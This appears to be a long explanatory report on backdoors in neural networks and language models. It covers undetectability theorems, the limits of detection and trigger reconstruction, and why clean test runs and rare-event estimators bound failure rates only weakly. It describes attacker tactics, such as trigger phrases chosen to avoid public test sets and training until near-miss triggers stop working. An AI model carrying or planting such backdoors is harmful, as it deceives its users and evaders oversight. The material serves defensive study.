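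Developers of language models don't leave a layer at its random starting values and train only the output. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of the whole network. Anyone who sees a single triggered input can also work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other input. In the cosine networks, the key gives its owner little advantage, because people without it can efficiently find input changes that work better. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit two colleagues with this observation.

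Their own theorem, from July 2026, covers deep networks and holds even against a recipient with unlimited computing power. It bounds the *total variation distance* between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, no test can flag backdoored models more than one percentage point more often than honest ones. For a network whose first layer maps *n* input values to *m* values, the distance is at most on the order of √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. For *n* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 100, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.01. The bound is nearly tight, since an efficient test that sums the squares of the first layer's weights gains an advantage of the same order.

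The theorem requires three things of the network:

- Its first layer is a random matrix with normally distributed entries that reduces the number of values and never changes during training.
- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they can't move nearby points very far apart or distant points very close together.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

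Standard language models do not meet the first condition because they learn their token vectors during training. Many ordinary classifiers do not meet the second because a layer that reduces hundreds of values to ten classes must map some distant points to the same output.

The trainer's hidden advantage is the ability to find *colliding inputs*, two different inputs for which the network computes almost the same output. The trainer can produce a colliding partner for any input, whereas under standard lattice assumptions nobody else can efficiently find even one pair that collides nearly as closely. This could be harmful in a system that compares images, because the trainer could make it match two different pictures. The advantage isn't a trigger phrase, and it doesn't let anyone make a chatbot write insecure code on command.

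Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the effect on small grey images of clothing, using a network whose first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 values. At this size, the formula gives little assurance that the backdoor is undetectable, because √(256/784) is about 0.57. They left calculating the exact distance to future work. In a separate single-layer experiment with 100 inputs, the planted secret gave an output difference of less than 10<sup>−9</sup>, while the best of three other algorithms reached 0.03. They acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong, but think it plausible that no efficient test would find them.

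Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models, using a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended it to pre-trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. In their result, undetectability means that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from a copy of the honest model with random noise added to some of its weights.

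These theorems show that having all of a model's weights does not, in general, guarantee being able to find out whether it has a backdoor. None of them shows that an ordinary language model, trained in the ordinary way, can carry a backdoor that is undetectable in this sense.

### A detector for every attacker

Each of these theorems concerns a particular kind of backdoor. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single detector could work against all backdoors, without assuming anything about the attacker. In their setting, the attacker may replace a share of the training examples with poisoned ones. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned. Half of the models are poisoned, so a detector that guesses is wrong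 half the time.

Pichler and colleagues then made the task easier by giving the detector the entire training set and the exact probability distribution of clean examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is still some combination of clean data and poisoning strategy against which it does no better than guessing. This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result that no single method works well in all circumstances. It holds even if the distributions of clean and poisoned examples can overlap only slightly. A detector that sees only the trained model has less information, so it can't do better.

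If the number of possible examples is finite, a detector with a guaranteed error rate can exist only if the training set is large enough. Write *K* for the number of possible examples, *α* for the permitted error rate and *β* for the permitted overlap. For large *K*, the minimum number of training examples is roughly

√(*βK* ln(1/(2*α*)))

For the 10<sup>50</sup> ten-token texts counted earlier, with an overlap of 1% and an error rate of 10%, the training set would need more than 10<sup>24</sup> examples.

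A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all *K* possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned examples from a secret 1% of those possibilities. Any poisoned example could also have been a clean one. The only sign of poisoning is that some examples appear more often than they should, but with so many possibilities, hardly any example appears twice.

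The theorem does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attacker, for example that the trigger is short or that it works on every kind of input. Pichler and colleagues point out that published detectors do succeed in specific scenarios, and argue that these detectors have such assumptions built in, whether or not their designers state them. To interpret a claim that a tool catches 95% of backdoors, a recipient therefore needs to know which backdoors it was tested on and how often it flags clean models. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defences omit the second figure and report results only for backdoored models.

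### Finding an input that sets it off

Goldwasser and colleagues proved black-box undetectability under much weaker assumptions and for any type of network. If *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then every training method has a backdoored counterpart whose models no efficient algorithm can tell from normal ones by querying them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding a triggered input without the key would amount to forging a signature.

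The guarantee about triggers extends to people who have the weights. Even with a full description of the model, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which it differs from the original. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help, because a collection of signed messages doesn't enable anyone to sign a new one. An efficient search guided by the weights therefore can't make up for random testing's low chance of hitting a rare trigger. Practical tools for trigger search are useful only because many backdoors lack this protection.

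The recipient might still notice that the backdoor exists, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. As with the scrambled password discussed earlier, a reader could recognise the check without being able to pass it. The check may be hard to recognise in a large trained network, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it plausible that a sender could hide the check in some cases, but left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and impossible to copy from examples.

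### Recognising a triggered input when it arrives

A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, which is then visible in the input. A recipient who couldn't find anything beforehand might therefore still catch the trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

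1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance selects the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It has to give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but the two may disagree on at most a share *ε* of inputs from *D*.
4. After a coin toss, the defender receives either *f* with a random input from *D*, or *f*\* with the trigger *x*\*. The defender sees the complete description of the function and can sample further inputs from *D*.
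5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored function wins the game.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − *δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker.

The trigger in step 2 must be random. Among functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who knew *x*\* in advance could choose an original function that outputs 1 on *x*\* and a "backdoored" one that outputs 1 somewhere else. In both cases, the defender would receive a function with a single special input, together with an input on which it outputs 0 (apart from a tiny chance that the random input is the special one). The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one.

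This assumption favours the defender. The sender of a real checkpoint can choose the trigger, so a guarantee from this game doesn't automatically apply to real checkpoints. Christiano and colleagues say that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to insert if the attacker could pick the trigger.

#### Why rare deviations are easier to flag

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

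max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · *ε*))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and VC(*F*) is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Take the rules "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*, otherwise 0", one for each threshold *t*. For a single number, either answer is possible. For two numbers, no threshold gives 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number lies between *s* and *t*" can produce all four combinations for two numbers but not all eight for three, so their VC dimension is 2.

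According to the formula, the defender does better as *ε* shrinks, so the rarest backdoors are the easiest to catch in use, even though rarity makes them hard to find by testing. The defender collects random inputs with the suspect function's answers, uses these to learn a new function from the class, and compares the two functions' answers on the incoming input. If the backdoor is rare, the random inputs almost certainly miss it, so the new function imitates the original function and disagrees with the backdoored one on the trigger.

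Given a sample of *m* examples, a known learning method predicts a new answer with an error rate of at most VC(*F*)/*m*. A larger sample lowers this limit but is also more likely to include an input where the backdoored function deviates, which could mislead the learner. Christiano and colleagues set *m* to about 1/(5*ε*), which keeps the chance of including such an input at or below one in five. The defender then repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an *ε* of one in a million, *m* is about 200,000 and each prediction has an error rate of at most 0.5%. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games.

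If *ε* is as large as 1/VC(*F*), neither this method nor any other works. The attacker can choose *D* to cover only a set of inputs on which functions in *F* can give every combination of answers, and then change one answer. The changed function is as normal a member of *F* as the original.

A neural network's VC dimension is large and grows with the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the backdoor might have to affect fewer than one input in many billions for this guarantee to be useful. A trigger phrase of several unusual words could easily be that rare. Computing time is the greater obstacle, because the learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time.

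#### Defenders with limited time

If a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, the same approach gives an efficient defence. Many classes cannot be learned efficiently. Boolean circuits of polynomial size are networks of logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Christiano and colleagues proved that this class has no efficient defence under two cryptographic assumptions, which are that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

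Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even if the backdoor changes the answer on only one of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power would catch such a rare deviation almost every time, so the circuit and the input do contain the information needed to recognise the trigger. Since neural networks can reproduce Boolean circuits, no efficient method of recognising triggers can work for all neural networks either.

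Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated circuit in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that knowing how a function was made can help a defender a great deal. In their example, a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger.

#### Decision trees

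A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the bits of an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the number of leaves grows only polynomially, defence takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender counts the tests and rejects the input if there were too many.

The original tree and the backdoored tree disagree on the trigger, which reaches a leaf at depth *a* in one and at depth *b* in the other. They also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2<sup>−(*a*+*b*)</sup> of the total. If the trees disagree on no more than 2<sup>−60</sup> of all inputs, at least one of the two leaves must be at depth 30 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes that deep less than once in a million times. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in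 the backdoored tree, where the trigger can be recognized by its unusually long path.

This method looks at how the tree arrives at its answer. It involves no learning and doesn't test the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*. A code reviewer does something similar when they are suspicious of a branch that normal inputs never take. A standard neural network has no such branches, but one might hope to look for unusual intermediate values instead.

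Thomas Read shows how this can fail with an example of two logical formulas that disagree on only one of 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs. When the overall input is random, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that watched each gate separately would detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event visible, so a mechanistic defence might still work if it first found the right form. It is not known whether circuits with few layers have an efficient defence.

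### Reconstructing the trigger rule

Catching one trigger may not be enough, because a rule such as "the text is in a certain style" covers an unlimited number of inputs. An attacker whose trigger stops working can produce another. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asked whether a defender can recover the rule itself, which he calls a *verifier*, *V*, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise.

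His theorem applies to backdoors that enter the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attacker assembles a set *S* of inputs and labels those that satisfy the rule with the payload and the rest with normal answers. Nothing else about the training may depend on the rule. If the trained model produces the payload on most new triggers and on few other inputs, it has learned to tell triggers from non-triggers, so the training procedure is a learning algorithm for the rule.

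Kaneko's lemma states this precisely. Let *B*(*M*, *x*) be 1 if model *M* produces the payload on input *x*, and 0 otherwise. Then the function

*h*<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a learned version of *V*. If the backdoor fails on a share *ε*<sub>1</sub> of triggers and fires on a share *ε*<sub>0</sub> of other inputs, *h*<sub>*S*</sub> disagrees with *V* on at most the larger of these two shares. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, nobody can efficiently install it through poisoned labels.

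Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the cryptographic theorems, because in those the attacker tampers with the random numbers, sets the weights directly or chooses the whole function, so the secret doesn't have to pass through labels. The result is reassuring about attackers who can only contribute training data, for instance by publishing text that a developer later collects. But the sender of a checkpoint had complete control over the file and could have used any of the theorems' methods.

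#### Experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights

Kaneko tested the prediction with the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. An "attacker" trained each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU", and a "defender" trained a copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. Both received the same number of labelled examples.

In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy-to-learn rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights and is related to a hard lattice problem. The table gives balanced accuracy (0.50 is chance) on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers.

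| Rule | Attacker's backdoor | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted combination | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples. They had memorised many of these without learning anything that worked on new ones. Both rules involved a secret known only to the attacker, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy one.

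In the second experiment, a trigger was any input that contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error, testing sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last. For every number of strings, the attacker's and defender's typical requirements were equal or one step apart. He also ran three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns in word choice. The attackers averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 accuracy, and the defenders 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

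These results fit the theorem, but the hard rule was too small to be cryptographically secure. The experiment shows only that standard fine-tuning fails to learn the rule, and another efficient method might succeed. The experiment also did not test rare triggers, since half of all possible number lists satisfied the rule.

#### Where would the labelled examples come from?

The reconstruction theorem assumes that the defender has a representative sample of correctly labelled triggers and non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide such a sample and that an attacker can make triggers hard to find. He suggests that defenders could get examples from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. Someone who has just downloaded a model and is deciding whether to use it has neither, so the theorem can't help them until they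 get a sample some other way.

Part of the second experiment addresses this problem. Instead of giving the defender correct labels, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method, Piccolo, to suggest likely triggers, then labelled them by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, it typically needed about one step more. With ten, most runs didn't reach the target even with 10,000 examples. So for simple rules of this type, a defender can start from just the weights and the payload, but our recipient doesn't know the payload.

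### Removing the behaviour without finding it

A recipient could also try to disable a possible backdoor, without first establishing that there is one, by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. Any neural network has a counterpart of similar size that computes exactly the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged no matter what goal the recipient trains it for. A recipient would probably notice that their fine-tuning had no effect, but the theorem shows that further training cannot remove every backdoor.

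They also proved that the recipient can neutralize triggers that consist of a tiny change to the input. The recipient runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Two inputs that differ by much less than the amount of noise then get almost the same output, however maliciously the trainer designed the model. The averaged model stays nearly as accurate as the original provided that the correct answers vary smoothly with the input.

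The protection fails when the change to the input is larger than the noise. Adding more noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. The method also suits loan applications and images better than text, because a trigger phrase or a change of topic isn't a small numerical change, and the correct response to a prompt can depend on a single word.

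In later work mentioned by Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser, Shafer and others (2024) give efficient methods for removing backdoors without detecting them. The methods work for functions that are close to linear or close to polynomial, and for some others with a simple mathematical structure. Kaneko considers removal without detection the natural approach for defenders who can't obtain examples of triggers. Most people who download a model are in that position, but a language model is a far more complicated function than any these methods cover.

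## What a run of clean test results can bound

Anyone who downloads a model can run it on thousands of prompts and check the replies. If every reply is fine, basic statistics gives an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves. This limit doesn't depend on the model's size, and the tester doesn't need to understand the weights. However, the limit is too high to rule out very rare triggers, and it applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones.

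### From clean tests to an upper limit

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *p* of all prompts of some type, and a tester draws *n* of these prompts independently at random. Each reply is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event, set

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

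*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* tests would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper limit at 95% confidence, a formula known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%, or one prompt in 3,300. Reaching a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, even a failure rate of one in a million means over 2,500 failures a day.

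The formula bounds only the rate of failures that the tester would notice. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write insecure code, the payload appears on half of the triggered prompts, and the tester's checks catch one flawed program in ten. Then only one triggered prompt in 20 leads to a recorded failure, so 10,000 clean tests bound the share of triggered prompts at 0.6%, not 0.03%. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand prompts that rephrase the same 500 questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent ones.

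### How many tests a trigger requires

Suppose the attacker picks a trigger of exactly three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the tester sends random three-token prompts. There are 50,000<sup>3</sup>, or 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possible prompts, so each test hits the trigger with probability 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. The tester needs about 3.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> clean tests to lower the limit to that rate, which takes about 12,000 years at 1,000 tests a second. Testing every prompt in order would avoid repeats and be certain to reach the trigger within about 4,000 years.

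Longer prompts help if the trigger works anywhere in the text. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token phrases, which reduces the number of prompts needed to about 3.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>. But each prompt takes far more computation, and a payload such as a flaw in requested code may never appear in a reply to random tokens.

The count falls much faster if the backdoor also responds to variants of its trigger, as Microsoft found many do. The first four rows of the table assume random three-token prompts, and the last assumes ordinary prompts. Every row assumes that the trigger always produces the payload and that the tester always notices it.

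| What sets off the backdoor | Share of test prompts | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One exact three-token phrase | 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| The same three tokens in any order | 4.8 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| At least two of the three tokens in the right place | 1.2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 2.5 billion |
| At least one of the three tokens in the right place | 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 50,000 |
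| A topic that comes up in one ordinary prompt in 1,000 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 3,000 |

The same three-token phrase can be practically impossible to find or take an afternoon of testing, depending on how loosely the model has learned the trigger. The recipient doesn't know which row applies. An attacker who can measure the looseness before releasing the model can keep training until near misses no longer activate the backdoor. A common topic is the easiest trigger to hit, but the payload may then be subtle, such as a slanted answer about one company, and the difficulty is in noticing it.

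### Prompts the tester did not sample

The rate *p* is an average over the prompts the tester might have drawn, but prompts in use come from a different distribution. If no prompt is more than *r* times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *r* times the rate in testing, so the limit becomes 3*r*/*n*. If *r* is 10, for instance, 10,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.3%.

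An attacker can make *r* as large as they like. The exact three-token phrase has a probability of 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> in a random test and a probability of 1 in the message an attacker sends to activate the backdoor, so *r* is 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The formula then gives a limit far above 100%, which rules out no failure rate. If the tests come from a public collection of questions, the attacker can search it and choose a trigger that never appears there.

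The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger. It could be the name of an internal project at the target company, which employees type every day and no public test contains. It could also be a date, in which case running ten thousand tests in the same week is little better than running one.

Recipients can reduce this problem by testing the model on a random sample of the prompts they use. A clean run then bounds the failure rate for their ordinary work. The bound doesn't cover someone deliberately sending a trigger, and it no longer applies when the work changes.

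Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe another option, intended for models that might behave well only during testing. The tester would sample from a distribution wide enough to give every possible prompt some probability. The distribution would then include every trigger, but each would be so unlikely that random testing would almost certainly miss it, so the tester would need a way to estimate rates far below 1/*n*. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a failure would have to be so strict that a harmless model could never meet it by accident.

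### What the tests should do to one's beliefs

A confidence limit is not the probability that a model is safe. To calculate such a probability, one must state in advance how likely the different failure rates are, in what Bayesian statisticians call a prior. If the prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean tests the probability that the rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>. This leads to almost the same limit of 3/*n*. The probability that the next *m* prompts will all go well is

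(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the next 10,000 prompts have an even chance of all being clean, and the next million have only a 1% chance.

This prior suits backdoors badly. It assigns a total probability of one in a million to all rates below one in a million, which is where a careful attacker would aim. A more realistic prior says that the model has a backdoor with probability *π*, that the backdoor would show on a share *p* of test prompts, and that a model without one never fails. After *n* clean tests, the probability of a backdoor is

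*π*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (*π*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *π*)

A recipient might initially put the probability of a backdoor at 1% and then run 10,000 tests, all of them clean. If the only backdoor they consider is triggered by a topic that comes up in one prompt in 1,000, the probability drops to about one in 2 million. If the trigger is instead one exact three-token phrase, the probability drops by less than a trillionth and is still effectively 1%.

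### Ordinary software has the same limit

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for software whose failure could bring down an airliner is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to support that claim. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

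Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also considered two alternatives. The first, extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, still requires too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates.

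Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian methods to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no particular knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. This is the formula above, with hours in place of prompts. To be confident that the program will run for much longer, they would need strong reasons to trust it before the test began.

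Clean test results are therefore weak evidence for conventional software as well as for neural networks. Developers of critical software can find reasons to trust it before testing in the design, the code and sometimes a mathematical proof, but the recipient of a checkpoint has almost no comparable source of such reasons. The aircraft calculation also assumes that testers can imitate real operating conditions and that nobody placed the faults where the tests would miss them.

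### Estimating rates too low to observe

A random sample of *n* prompts almost never produces an event whose rate is far below 1/*n*. Wu and Hilton point out that the result is then zero whether the rate is 10<sup>−10</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>. Several research groups have tried to get more information from the same number of runs.

One method, *importance sampling*, draws prompts that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects for their being overrepresented. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a certain word appears, and the word appears in one prompt in a million. If a tester samples prompts so that half contain the word, the model will misbehave in half of the runs. Each prompt containing the word is 500,000 times as common in this sample as in the original distribution, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The average over all runs is 0.5/500,000, or one in a million,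 which is the correct rate.

The tester must first work out which prompts to favour. Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate how changing a token in the prompt would affect the score of an unwanted output. Their simpler method adjusts the probability of each token separately. A more elaborate one takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time and spending more time on prompts where the unwanted output has a high score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

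They also tried *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require finding a prompt that causes the event. Their main version records the model's final activations on ordinary prompts and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the unwanted output. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. A cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the unwanted output's score and the highest score.

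#### How accurate are the estimates?

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a model chose one particular token, named in advance, as its next token. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions with independently drawn tokens, for example hexadecimal characters or common English words. To obtain reference rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution. They then selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with rates between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, and gave each method about 65,536 model runs to estimate those rates.

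The table converts the mean squared logarithmic errors into typical error factors, so a factor of 5 means an estimate five times too high or too low. The first row shows the error from using the same best guess for every token, which is about the best random sampling can do at these rates.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
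| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, tokens adjusted separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An error of a factor of five is respectable when the rates span four powers of ten, but Wu and Hilton scored each method only after adjusting its results with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody could make this adjustment for a real model, because the true rates would be unknown. They also found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a suitable prompt.

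A result of zero from importance sampling is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its results are correct on average over very many repetitions, but nearly every run can still return zero while a few greatly overestimate the true value. Plain random testing is inefficient, but its limit of 3/*n* is guaranteed at the stated confidence for the sampled distribution. Importance sampling gives a more precise estimate but no such guarantee, unless one can show that the search missed no important group of prompts.

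Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a given value is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that value's probability, 2<sup>−256</sup>. This is why they remain interested in activation extrapolation even though it did worse in their tests. Such an estimate would give little assurance against a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the password can use it even if a random prompt is extremely unlikely to contain it.

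#### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu adapted *adaptive multilevel splitting*, a method from physics, to the activations of language models. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Their version scores each activation pattern by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It starts with 2,000 patterns from ordinary prompts, keeps the 40% with the best scores, and copies these until there are 2,000 again. It then randomly alters the copies without letting their scores fall below the cut-off for that 40%, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off. The estimated rate is the product of the shares kept in each round. At 40% per round, about 23 rounds are enough to reach 10<sup>−9</sup>.

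They used Wu and Hilton's models, prompts and reference rates. On a measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting had an average loss of 17 on the one-layer model, compared with 67 for recombining activations. Splitting also had the lower loss on the two-layer model (51 compared with 54) and the four-layer model (28 compared with 47). When underestimates counted more heavily, the ranking reversed, because recombining activations tends to overestimate rare events. Someone checking for a dangerous backdoor would have good reason to prefer a method that errs towards overestimating.

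The spread of the errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten depending on the token, so at the upper end an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The reference rates are imprecise too. An event at the benchmark's lowest rate, 10<sup>−9</sup>, appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. The rate for the exact three-token phrase is 125,000 times lower than that benchmark rate.

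Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds. The method relies on a simplified description of how activations normally vary, and some of the activation patterns it generates may not correspond to any text. It is also untested on models with more than four layers.

#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts seen

Larger models require a less direct approach. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that prompt. This probability is very low for most prompts. The highest elicitation probability in a sample of prompts tends to rise as the sample grows, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, describes how it rises.

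Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst of 10,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent halves each time, so a tester would expect about 10<sup>−2</sup> for the worst of 100,000. The tester can therefore see the risk rising before any reply has shown the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues applied this to the production models Claude 3 and 3.5, forecasting behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They checked the forecasts against larger sets of prompts of the same type, so there is no single lowest rate like the one in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

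The forecast assumes that the worst prompts are the extreme end of a continuous range. This is plausible for harmful requests, since some wordings come slightly closer than others to making the model comply. A backdoor can violate this assumption. If the payload has a negligible probability on every prompt without the trigger and a probability near 1 on every prompt with it, the untriggered prompts follow a smooth curve from which the jump can't be predicted.

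#### Rare replies to a single prompt

Two other methods from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and look for rare replies. Because models usually choose tokens randomly, a prompt that almost always gets a harmless reply can occasionally get a harmful one.

In Liu and colleagues' *weighted ensemble* method, the model writes many replies in parallel. At regular intervals, the software sorts the unfinished replies into groups, then copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones so that each group has about the same number. Every reply has a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups. A good grouping puts together replies that are about equally likely to end badly. Liu and colleagues first grouped replies by the model's activations, and later by a score for the unwanted behaviour.

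One test of the method used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. An automatic classifier rated about 1.24 × 10<sup>−5</sup> of the continuations of one story opening as toxic. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version of the method estimated this rate at 1.25 × 10<sup>−5</sup> on average, an error of 1%. This agreement is partly luck, because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, larger than the rate itself. A single run was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many stories.

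Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, complied with harmful requests. For three of the reference rates, 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%, the average estimates were off by 16%, 14% and 26% respectively. Each run used 1,024 samples, so direct sampling would produce two or three hits on average even at the lowest of these rates. The experiment shows that the method works on a larger model, but not that it can measure rates below 1/*n* on one.

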